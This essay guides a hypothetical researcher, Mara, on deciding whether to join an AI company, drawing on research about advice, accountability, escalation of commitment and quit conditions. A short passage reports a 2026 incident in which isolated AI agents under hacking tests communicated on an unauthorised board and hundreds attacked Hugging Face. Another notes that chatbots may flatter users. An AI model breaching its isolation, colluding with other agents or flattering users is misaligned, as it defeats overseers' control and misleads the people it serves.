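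Mara already has an opinion about whether to join, but she may not have one yet about narrower questions, such as how often the company has delayed a release for safety reasons. She could collect her advisers' answers to those questions before forming her own. When she does have an opinion, writing it down first probably won't make her much more stubborn, because students who knew the food made errors of about the same size whether or not they had recorded a first estimate.

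Discounting advice made the students less accurate because the other estimates were honest and came from randomly chosen people who knew as much as they did. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the same habit can be sensible in ordinary life, where trusting the wrong person can do great harm. Mara's advisers may well have reasons to mislead her or themselves, so she shouldn't simply average their answers. She also shouldn't treat advisers who got their views from one another as independent. The advice of three friends on the same team at the company might be worth little more than the advice of one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite earlier work in which agreement among sources that weren't independent made people too confident, while independent sources made them more accurate.

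### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

A friend at the company might tell Mara, "I own a lot of shares, so take this with a pinch of salt." *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that such disclosures can leave the person receiving the advice worse off.

Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw from about three feet away for ten seconds. Other students, who had examined each jar closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

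| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the advisers' incentive. Estimators discounted this advice a little more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because very high and very low guesses cancelled out. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure. Estimators also earned less after disclosure, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

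The result was hard to interpret because the students generally undervalued the coins, so inflated advice could bring their estimates closer to the true value. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using houses near their university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,000.

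*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate after giving a warning. They may expect the other person to discount what they say, or the warning may make them feel less guilty about exaggerating.

Later experiments give conflicting results on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which it reduced bias, such as when advisers had a reputation to protect or clients could punish bad advice. They object that advisers in these studies knew the right answer to within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, while most biased advisers outside the laboratory believe what they say. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection seems sound for Mara's friend, who may sincerely think the company is wonderful.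 Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found that requiring disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Mara can ask her friend about things she can check, which would make his situation more like the ones in which disclosure worked. He can easily exaggerate how much the company cares about safety, but he would take a risk by misreporting when it last delayed a release. She should also avoid giving him her decision over dinner. Cain and Banker describe research in which people felt pressure to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would seem like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser.

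### Why advisers recommend what they wouldn't choose

People with no financial interest still give advice that differs from what they would do themselves. Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, gave 138 people an imaginary choice between two jobs that differed in two respects. People advising an acquaintance favored the job that was better in the more important respect more often than people choosing for themselves did. In another of their studies, a real budget cut was going to force some students to change their major. Students advising someone in another department favored staying with the current major more often than students deciding for themselves did.

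Kray and Gonzalez think advisers focus on one prominent feature, while people making their own choices try to balance several. That could help Mara if her adviser focuses on the risk of catastrophe and ignores the attractive office. But an adviser might just as easily focus on the salary, especially if Mara doesn't say what she wants to achieve.

Advisers are also cautious. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015) describes a survey in which female gynecologists told patients to have mammograms earlier and more often than they had them themselves. It also reports that, across 18 studies, people took fewer risks when choosing for others than for themselves. This difference appeared almost entirely in choices where the other person might lose something. One reason may be that people expect more blame for a loss than credit for a gain.

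A friend can be cautious on Mara's behalf without being cautious about AI. He may worry that she will regret giving up $1.6 million or be miserable in a stressful job. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe aren't part of the conversation, and they won't blame him for his advice. Mara should therefore ask two separate questions: which job would be better for her, and which would be better for the world.

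Dana and Cain suggest asking "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?", because an adviser describing his own choice may feel less responsible for the other person's. They also report some evidence that advisers who want to be liked reinforce what the other person already believes, even when they know better. If Mara begins by saying how excited she is, an adviser who has doubts may repeat her opinion back to her.

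### Advising oneself by name

If Mara can't find a suitable adviser, she could try thinking about her decision as if it were somebody else's. In the first experiment in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014), 104 students in relationships imagined either that their own partner had cheated on them or that a friend's partner had cheated on the friend. The researchers measured "wise reasoning", which included recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, looking for a compromise and seeing several possible outcomes. Students who thought about their friend scored about one standard deviation higher than those who thought about themselves.

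In a second experiment, with 120 students, some used "I" and "me" while thinking about their own situation, and others used their own name and "he" or "she". Those who used their name scored higher, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them and students thinking about a friend. A third experiment found similar results in adults aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80.

Grossmann and colleagues (2021) later found in a preregistered test that reflecting in the third person improved wise reasoning compared with reflecting in the first person or with no instruction about pronouns. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, describe the evidence for the difference between reasoning about oneself and about others as robust. These results are encouraging, but the studies measured how people reasoned, not whether they reached the right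 conclusion. The scoring is also debatable because it counts seeking a compromise as wise, which isn't obviously true for someone whose partner has cheated.

Mara could write about her decision in the third person: "Mara has an offer from an AI company. What doesn't she know about it?" This takes a few minutes, and she might notice a gap she had overlooked. But her problem is that she wants the job, which is different from a betrayed partner's hurt feelings. She would still stand to gain $600,000 however she wrote about it, so she would still need to check what she wrote with someone else.

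### Asking a chatbot

Mara may also be tempted to ask a chatbot, which has no career or friendships to protect, but its answers can still be biased. Reinforcement learning from human feedback will make it more flattering if people prefer answers that agree with them. Its developer may be the company that wants to hire her. Even if nobody there set out to influence applicants, the company chose what to train the model on and which answers to reward.

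A rival's chatbot wouldn't be neutral either. The rival might prefer that Mara didn't join its competitor, but both companies have an interest in making work at frontier companies seem respectable.

She can test for flattery by describing both offers in two separate conversations, saying she is leaning towards the company in one and the nonprofit in the other, and keeping everything else the same. If the recommendation changes with her leaning, she has learned nothing from it about the jobs. If it stays the same, flattery is less likely, but the model could still be biased towards its developer in both conversations. Asking a chatbot for questions to put to the company is safer than asking it which job to take.

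### How Mara could ask

Mara can reduce several of these problems by settling the procedure before she talks to anyone:

1. She chooses four advisers before telling any of them which way she is leaning, and writes down what she expects each to say. If she expects four people to say yes, she replaces at least one.
2. She sends them all the same page, with half of it about the company and half about the nonprofit. Beforehand, she asks someone else to read it and guess which job she prefers. If the guess is right and easy to make, she rewrites the page.
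3. She asks each adviser to reply in writing, before any discussion, with the chance that joining would do more good than the nonprofit job and the main reason for that figure.
4. She writes down her own figure before opening the replies and again after reading each one.

Suppose Mara starts at 75 percent. A researcher at the company says 85, a campaigner says 15, a retired nuclear safety engineer says 40 and her old supervisor says 60. Their average is 50 percent. If she gave her own opinion the same weight as each of theirs, she would end at 55 percent. If she ends at 70 instead, she has moved only 5 of the 25 points towards her advisers' average.

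She might have good reasons for moving so little, because she may know more about the role than they do. But she should also compare how far she moved for each adviser. Suppose the researcher's reply moved her from 75 to 80, half of the way to his figure, and the campaigner's moved her back to 75, only a thirteenth of the way to his. If the researcher gave her a fact she could confirm and the campaigner gave her a slogan, the difference is reasonable. If the two replies were about equally well argued, she probably gave more weight to the one she wanted to hear.

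Discussion is still useful, but it should come after this. The engineer may have misunderstood the job, and the campaigner may know something he left out of a short reply. After the discussion, Mara can record her figure again and note which fact or argument changed it.

If she joins, she will need people like this again, and they will be harder to find. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that not everyone they talk to earns a living from its success. It also suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside group focused on safety.

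A friend who works outside Anthropic may still not be independent, since the company's shareholders may come to fund much of the AI safety research done elsewhere. Mara could arrange now for two or three of her advisers, including someone whose income doesn't come from AI, to answer the same questions every six months.

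## Writing out one's reasons and answering for them before deciding

Mara's advisers gave her their opinions of the two jobs. She could also write out her own reasons and explain them to someone who will question her. In 1772, the scientist Joseph Priestley was wondering whether to give up a comfortable life in Leeds to become librarian to Lord Shelburne, an influential patron who paid well. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Benjamin Franklin told him to list the reasons for and against in two columns over three or four days, then judge which side was heavier. Priestley took the job after almost six months.

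Franklin's method doesn't require showing the columns to anyone, so someone who wants the job can fill them to suit himself. Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before making up one's mind, that one will have to justify the decision to others. Someone who faces objections only after announcing a choice already has a position to defend.

### When having to justify a decision improves thinking

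Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability makes people more self-critical only under particular conditions. People must know before they commit themselves that they will be held accountable. They mustn't know what the audience thinks, or they can just agree with it. The audience should be well informed and want an accurate answer, which makes bluffing harder. It should also judge how people reached their decision, not just what they decided. In remarks published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

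One of the underlying experiments shows how much the timing matters. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a nuclear weapons freeze. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others did so afterwards.

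Scorers then rated the writing from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", meaning how far it recognised and connected different sides of an issue. A participant who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1. Another, who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity when they wrote before taking a position | Complexity when they wrote afterwards |
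|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and less complex if they wrote them down afterward. Everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before rating the policies. So knowing early that someone will question her isn't enough for Mara, who also has to do the thinking before she commits herself.

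Taking a position anonymously did no detectable harm, which is encouraging for Mara, who already leans towards joining but hasn't accepted. However, rating a few items on a questionnaire commits a person much less than wanting a job for weeks.

When participants wrote down their thoughts first and knew the other person's politics, their opinions moved towards that person's. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, they averaged about 5.5 when the other person was liberal, 4.4 when the other person was conservative, and 4.8 when their answers were anonymous. The thoughts they had listed explained part of the shift, so Tetlock and his colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as the other person did, not just said what would please. Mara's interviewers, who plainly hoped she would join, may have influenced her in the same way.

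The experiment measured how people thought but couldn't test whether they were right, because the death penalty question has no agreed answer. Even the best group averaged only 2.05 out of 7. In Tetlock's prediction studies, harder thinking didn't always make people more accurate, so there is better evidence that accountability makes people think harder than that it makes them right.

### Better defences instead of better judgments

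Tetlock and his colleagues call the opposite effect "defensive bolstering", in which people who have to answer for a position they have already taken spend most of their effort finding reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong. A tough audience can make this worse. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and his colleagues describe, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

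If Mara accepts the offer on Monday and has dinner with her most critical friend on Tuesday, she may get better at defending her decision without changing her mind. She might also mistake this for progress, because she would now have an answer to every objection he raised.

Accountability looks no more dependable in later reviews. Hall (2015) links it to benefits but also to harms, including flawed performance evaluations and increased age stereotyping. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) considers it as a remedy for failures such as the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It concludes that accountability is "no panacea" and that agencies should first test any new form of it in controlled field trials.

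The results may also differ outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with real staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. An AI company employee who has to justify a safety concern to a manager with a launch date is probably in much the same position.

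Laboratory research generally favours judging people on their process rather than their results, though *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes blind spots in that research. Mara's reader mostly has to judge her process, because the results of her decision may take years to appear and nobody will see what would have happened if she had chosen differently. But she could follow an impeccable process and still use bad estimates, so the reader has to question those too.

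### Whether analysing reasons makes choices worse

Writing out reasons could do harm. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already assessed. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who had analysed the jams and 0.55 for those who hadn't, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

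The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. A student might write that a jam is chunky and then rate it by its chunkiness, although that had little to do with how much she enjoyed it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that people who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it a few weeks later. The researchers accept that reflection might make people's attitudes better informed, but assume that people often choose well when nobody asks them to analyse their reasons.

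The jam study has weaknesses, as The MIT Press Reader points out. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up their reactions to different jams. In an early version, students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but only five students did this.

There doesn't appear to be a direct replication of the jam study. Researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after careful thought. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) report several such failures in *The unconscious thought advantage*, and a later experiment with almost 400 people also found no benefit from distraction. These results weaken the case that thinking generally makes decisions worse. They don't refute the jam study, because asking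 people for their reasons is different from letting them think.

Even if the jam result is real, it would apply to Mara only if her first reaction to the job were a good guide. A student who enjoys a jam has direct evidence of how it tastes, but Mara can't directly observe how her work would affect the risk of catastrophe. She also has never made this decision before and seen how it turned out. Her first reaction includes her wish for the money, which she is trying to correct for. So she can't safely leave this part of the decision to instinct.

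Other parts of her decision are more like judging jam. She may have a good sense of whether she would enjoy working with the team, and could talk herself out of it by listing the office's attractions. She may also feel a vague unease about how a manager answered a question. That is harder to put into words than "access to the best models", so a list of reasons could leave out the more important observation. She should write the unease down anyway, without inventing an explanation for it.

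### Carlsmith's public explanation

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith's account of why he joined the company, is a useful real example to compare with these conditions. He writes that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like, and he isn't sure that joining is the right decision.

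He also raises objections to his own reasons. His job is to help write the specification of how Claude should behave, yet he says most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their specification. He replies that a badly written specification could be dangerous even if a model obeyed it, and that its contents also affect other risks, such as people misusing AI. He says he feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison could mislead him, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

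| Condition for better thinking | Whether Carlsmith's essay meets it |
|---|---|
| The audience's views are unknown | Partly. Forum readers disagree about these jobs, but his new employer's communications staff saw the essay first. |
| The audience is well informed and wants accuracy | Largely. Many readers had followed the arguments for years, though some had a side to defend. |
| The audience judges the process | Partly. He sets out much of his reasoning, but declines to explain how he compared this job with his alternatives. |
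| He wrote before committing himself | No. He had accepted the job and already left Open Philanthropy. |

The missing comparison matters because the job's counterfactual impact depends on what he would have done instead. He discusses financial incentives as a possible source of bias but doesn't say how much he will earn, and a commenter later asked about this.

Much of the essay is about what might be wrong with his choice, even though he published it after accepting, when one would expect him to defend that choice. He may have done this thinking before he accepted. He had published many of his main views on AI before joining, which he counts as some protection against his new colleagues' influence. But admitting doubts can also be a good defence, because readers who fear that AI could kill everyone would trust a new Anthropic employee less if he played down the danger. We can't tell from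 the essay which explanation is right, because he published it too late for its doubts to stop him from accepting.

The late challenge about his equity prompted Carlsmith to think some more, and he called it a good nudge, but it didn't change his plan.

Carlsmith also wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if Anthropic kept him from doing as much public writing as he wanted. Readers can partly check whether this has happened. His forum profile lists a talk and an essay on AI in December and January, soon after he started, which is a good sign, though only he knows how much he wanted to write.

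### Mara's memo

Mara can meet the condition that Carlsmith's essay didn't, because she hasn't replied to either employer. She needs a reader whose opinion she doesn't know, which rules out her four advisers, since she has already read their figures. She chooses Dr Lindqvist, who examined her thesis and has since advised a regulator on AI. They arrange to talk in a week, and only then does Mara write the memo:

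> 3 March. I will decide on 17 March and haven't accepted either offer. I think there is a 60 percent chance that joining the company would do more good than taking the nonprofit job. That estimate depends on four premises. I think there is a 55 percent chance that someone equally able would take the job if I refused. I would raise that if the team quickly filled the place of the last person who declined, and lower it if the team never filled it. I give 60 percent to my being more careful than that person. I would raise that if old colleagues remember me stopping work because of a risk, and lower it if they remember me letting risks pass. I also give 60 percent to this company being safer than its rivals. I would raise that if it held back a model even though that hurt its business, and lower it if it dropped a safeguard that its rivals kept. I give 50 percent to my leaving if things go wrong.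 I would raise that if I can say today what "wrong" means, and lower it if I can't or if I couldn't live on the nonprofit's salary. I want the extra $400,000 a year, the prestige and the chance to work on the newest models. I have also told several interviewers how much I want to join, while two close friends would be disappointed in me if I joined. I felt uneasy when the manager changed the subject after I asked about the last release, and I don't know why.

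Dr Lindqvist can find a problem in Mara's reasoning without knowing which job is better. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 10 percent, but Mara gives her conclusion 60 percent. She may have a good explanation, since joining could be right even if one of the premises is false. But then her confidence depends on a reason she hasn't written down. If she says she expects to influence the company's safety policy, she should add that as a fifth premise, with its own probability and evidence.

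Mara asks Dr Lindqvist to question the memo for half an hour without revealing which job she herself prefers. If Mara guesses the preference from Lindqvist's tone, she may start shifting her view towards it, as participants in the 1989 experiment did. They should also agree that changing the figures is an acceptable result of the conversation, or Mara may feel obliged to defend what she wrote on 3 March.

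Nobody appears to have tested a memo like this on people deciding whether to take a job. The experiments support the order of events and the choice of reader more than any particular layout. A skilled writer could also fill the page with thoughtful doubts and still be certain to accept, so Dr Lindqvist should ask which answer in the last two columns would make Mara refuse, and whether Mara has tried to get it. Mara has two weeks, which is enough time for a ten-minute phone call to the team about the last person who declined.

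## Writing down in advance when one would quit

In her memo, Mara gave herself only a 50 percent chance of leaving the company if things go wrong, and said she would raise that estimate if she could say today what "wrong" means. She can define it by writing a quit condition, an event she decides in advance she will leave over.

William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, recommends something similar to whole companies. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he says that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because a rival's victory would be worse should write down when they would stop, and have a plan for stopping. Saunders hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because Hitler might get the atomic bomb and resigned once he could tell that Hitler wouldn't.

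### What a quit condition contains

"I will leave if it becomes unsafe" sounds like a quit condition, but Mara could work at the company for ten years without ever having to act on it. If the company released a model before finishing its tests, she could say that the remaining tests were minor. She would be deciding what "unsafe" means at the moment when she had most to lose by leaving. A usable condition has four parts:

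1. **An observable event.** The company releases a model without finishing the tests listed in its safety policy on the day Mara signs her contract.
2. **A date for review.** Mara checks every March and September, even if nothing seems wrong.
3. **A judge other than Mara.** Dr Lindqvist, who questioned her memo, decides whether the event has happened.
4. **A default action.** If it has, Mara resigns within 30 days.

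Whatever Mara thinks of the company by then, it can fail this test. The review date matters because if standards slip a little with each release, as in one of her premortem stories, no single event would prompt her to check the condition. The default matters because an employee who does nothing normally stays.

As the judge, Dr Lindqvist can use only public information and whatever Mara may lawfully tell her. A colleague would know more but probably owns shares. Mara can reduce the problem by choosing events that can be checked from public information. She should also say what happens if Dr Lindqvist can't tell whether one has occurred. Saunders counts it as a warning sign when important information is withheld, so missing information should at least lead to a review.

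### Why people stay with a failing plan

If Mara stayed because of the years she had already put in, that would be escalating commitment. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Brockner, 1992) reviews evidence that people do this partly out of self-justification, because stopping would mean admitting that their earlier effort was wasted. Mara would have to admit that she had spent two years making a dangerous technology more powerful, against the advice of two close friends.

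The idea became well known through a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, who found that people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. Attempts to repeat his result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) found no sign of the effect among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. So Mara can't assume that responsibility for a decision always makes people cling to it.

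Mara would also have social reasons to stay. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments, with 3,888 people, on whether persisting with a plan signals trustworthiness. It concludes that people who persist are both trusted and trustworthy. If that's right, Mara's colleagues may trust her less for leaving. She needn't be irrational to care about that, but their good opinion isn't evidence about whether the work is dangerous.

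### Targets set beforehand

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who had made the decision, setting minimum targets and changing policy if the project missed them, and judging decision-makers on how they decided rather than on how things turned out.

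The second measure, setting targets, is close to a quit condition. Mara could use the first by telling her friends now that she might leave within two years and would not see that as a disgrace. The third, accountability, looks less dependable. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They found no effect of accountability when they followed the original procedure closely, or when they used a larger sample and a stronger manipulation, but they didn't test the targets.

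Much of the other evidence about targets is discouraging for people who write their own. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments in which senior executives decided whether to abandon a failing product. Setting their own stopping rule at launch hardly reduced the executives' commitment to the product. A rule from an informed outside source worked better, and handing the decision to a new person worked slightly better still, but no method completely removed the bias toward continuing.

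Boulding and colleagues suggest that the executives' own rules failed because accurate rules for complex situations are hard to write. They also found that executives distorted new information to make the product look more successful than it was. Both problems would affect Mara, who doesn't yet know which tests matter most or what a normal delay looks like. A former employee of the company or an outside evaluator could help her choose the events.

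There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory for using a separate judge. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one.

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave American business students a case about a company that makes car valves. Some imagined that they had launched a new valve and managed it for two years, while others took over from somebody else. Half of each group read that the valve had to hold at least 25 percent of the market. All of them then learned that its share had fallen from 25.25 to 23.75 percent, and decided whether to continue:

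| Who launched the valve | Continued when there was a 25% minimum | Continued when there was no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 77% | 67% |
| Somebody else | 69% | 35% |

The difference for students who had launched the valve could easily be due to chance, but the difference for newcomers is large. Liang attributes this to the minimum giving students an easier goal than the company's original forecast. Compared with 25 percent, a share of 23.75 percent looked like a near miss that a little effort would fix. In a second experiment, some students read that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10 percent. The share fell to 9.5 percent, and 60 percent of these students continued anyway.

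These students had a numerical threshold but nobody to enforce it. The experiments don't show what would have happened if an outsider had decided whether the valve had failed, or if stopping had been automatic. But Mara should be wary of conditions that the company can narrowly miss. If she resolves to leave unless safety staff get at least 10 percent of the computing power, 9.5 percent will look like progress. A yes-or-no condition, such as whether the company has deleted a promise, is harder to narrowly miss.

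### If-then plans

Mara could also word her condition as an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Someone who wants to exercise might decide, "If it is seven o'clock on Monday, I will put on my running shoes." In *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. A later review by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, *The when and how of planning*, covered 642 tests and also found benefits, which were larger when people were highly motivated.

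In *Setting One's Mind on Action*, Gollwitzer (2015) describes strong commitment to a goal as necessary but often insufficient, and presents plans as help with the remaining difficulties. Someone who skips a run usually still wants to be fit, but after two years at the company, Mara may no longer want to leave. A plan designed to help her act on that wish may then do little.

*Implementation intentions and disengagement from a failing course of action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) provides evidence closer to her situation. Some participants planned to change course if things went badly, while others planned to stop and assess whether their course was still appropriate. When bad experiences preceded the failure, both kinds of plan led more people to abandon the failing course. This is encouraging, but those participants did not have to give up a career, a group of friends and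 unvested shares.

Mara should therefore use the if-then plan for a small first step, such as "If the company deletes a safety promise, I will email Dr Lindqvist the same day." Emailing takes much less resolve than resigning, and doing it the same day starts the process before she has had a week to think of reasons why the promise didn't matter.

### Three events at AI companies

Real events show how much the wording of a quitting condition matters. The conditions below are invented, and it is much easier to write one that fits an event after the event has happened.

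In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. 80,000 Hours recounts that several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and that the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

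Suppose an employee had written, "I will leave if OpenAI breaks a major safety promise." That condition probably wouldn't have been met before the resignations, because the company still had more than three years to deliver. A condition with a date could have been met by then. For example, a team member could have resolved to review their position in March 2024 if the team had received less than a sixth of the promised computing power, the share it would have received after eight months if OpenAI had supplied it evenly. The company might have had a good reason to start slowly, such as a team that was still hiring, so a shortfall would have been a better reason to review the position than to resign at once. Employees on other teams might not have known about the shortfall. Any employee could have used a simpler condition, "OpenAI dissolves the team," but it would have been met only after the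 damage was done.

Saunders worked on that team, and his account of resigning describes a gradual loss of trust. He proposed changes to people in power and felt ignored. When OpenAI was drafting its framework for dangerous capabilities, he was disturbed that the first version didn't rule out releasing a system in the highest risk category. OpenAI added a commitment after he and others objected, but the chief executive still had the main say over releases. Then the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive in November 2023. None of these events obviously required him to resign, and a condition for quitting based on any one of them might have missed the pattern.

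Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced the policy containing that pledge. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

An employee who had written "I will leave if Anthropic violates its safety policy" would have had no reason to leave, because the company changed the policy and continuing without a pause was no longer a violation. "I will leave if Anthropic stops taking safety seriously" wouldn't have been met either, because the new policy introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports, and an employee could sincerely have called it an improvement. But a condition that named the pledge to pause would have been met on 24 February, when the new policy took effect.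 Mara should therefore save a copy of her company's policy on the day she signs and base her conditions on that copy.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

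Many people who fear AI would probably have written conditions about deaths or about a model that tries to take power, and these would not have been triggered. "A serious safety incident" might have been, but an employee could have replied that nobody died, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, and that the company responded responsibly. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. "One of our systems breaks into another organisation's computers without permission" would clearly have been triggered, but only on 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Very few people would have thought to write that condition in 2024.

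In all three cases, a typical vague condition would have left the employee free to stay. The specific conditions would have been met, but writing them required luck or a good knowledge of how such companies fail.

### Yellow lines, red lines and thresholds

80,000 Hours advises employees to be ready to quit. They should keep enough money to leave, and constantly ask themselves whether they could move to another job and whether their current decisions are making that harder. They should also notice if the company moves them into a role that no longer has the effect they wanted. This advice would help Mara act on a condition for quitting, but it doesn't cover which events should make her leave.

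In an online discussion of whether anyone should work at these companies, one commenter suggested that employees publicly commit to two kinds of line. They would seriously consider leaving if their company crossed a yellow line, and would leave if it crossed a red one. Mara could list an unexplained reduction in testing as a yellow line and a lie to regulators about a test result as a red line.

Declaring her lines in public would make it embarrassing for Mara to ignore them, but it might also discourage her from correcting a badly drawn one, since she would have to explain the change to people who might suspect she was making it to keep her job. An employer might also hesitate to give sensitive work to someone who has announced when she would leave. Showing the lines to two or three people she respects would keep much of the pressure to stick to them and avoid some of these problems.

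Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that if he ran an AI company, no single capability threshold would settle whether to pause. He might accept a very powerful system if there were strong evidence that it wasn't trying to take over. If a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he wouldn't want to be part of the project. In the wide range of cases between these, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh at the company and carry on.

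This is a good objection to "I will leave when a model can do the work of an AI researcher," because the danger also depends on the safeguards. But Mara can write a two-part condition, such as leaving if a model can do that work and the company hasn't shown outside reviewers how it would control the model. Karnofsky's own clear case combines a capability with evidence about the system's goals.

His question about the grey area is harder to turn into a condition, because if Mara has to predict what leaving would achieve, she can always say that a single resignation won't change anything. Her situation also differs from that of a company, which may lose its influence over the race if it pauses. Mara's main contribution is making models more capable, and leaving would end that contribution even if nobody noticed. Her first premise was that someone else would then do the work, and she can check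 it the same way as before.

Saunders thinks the safest default is for people to leave if they see bad decisions going uncorrected, or if they can't trust those in charge and see no way to hold them accountable. Most of his warning signs require judgment, so they work better as reasons to reconsider staying than as fixed conditions for quitting.

### Keeping a resolution after learning more

There are three serious objections to quit conditions. Mara can reinterpret them, the worst events may be ones she didn't foresee, and it can be irrational to keep a resolution after learning something new.

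An outside judge and a saved copy of the policy answer much of the first objection. Mara can also write down the excuses she expects to make for staying, such as that a rival is catching up, that the old test was outdated, or that her team needs her until the next release. If she writes in March that none of these would be enough by itself, she can't later present one of them as a new reason.

For unforeseen events, she could add a general condition. Twice a year, she would describe to her four advisers the worst thing the company had done since the last review. If three of them thought she would have listed it had she foreseen it, she would treat it as a yellow line. This rule is vaguer than the others, but she couldn't exploit the vagueness because her advisers would decide whether the rule applied. It might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have let someone in Saunders's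 position present several smaller events together.

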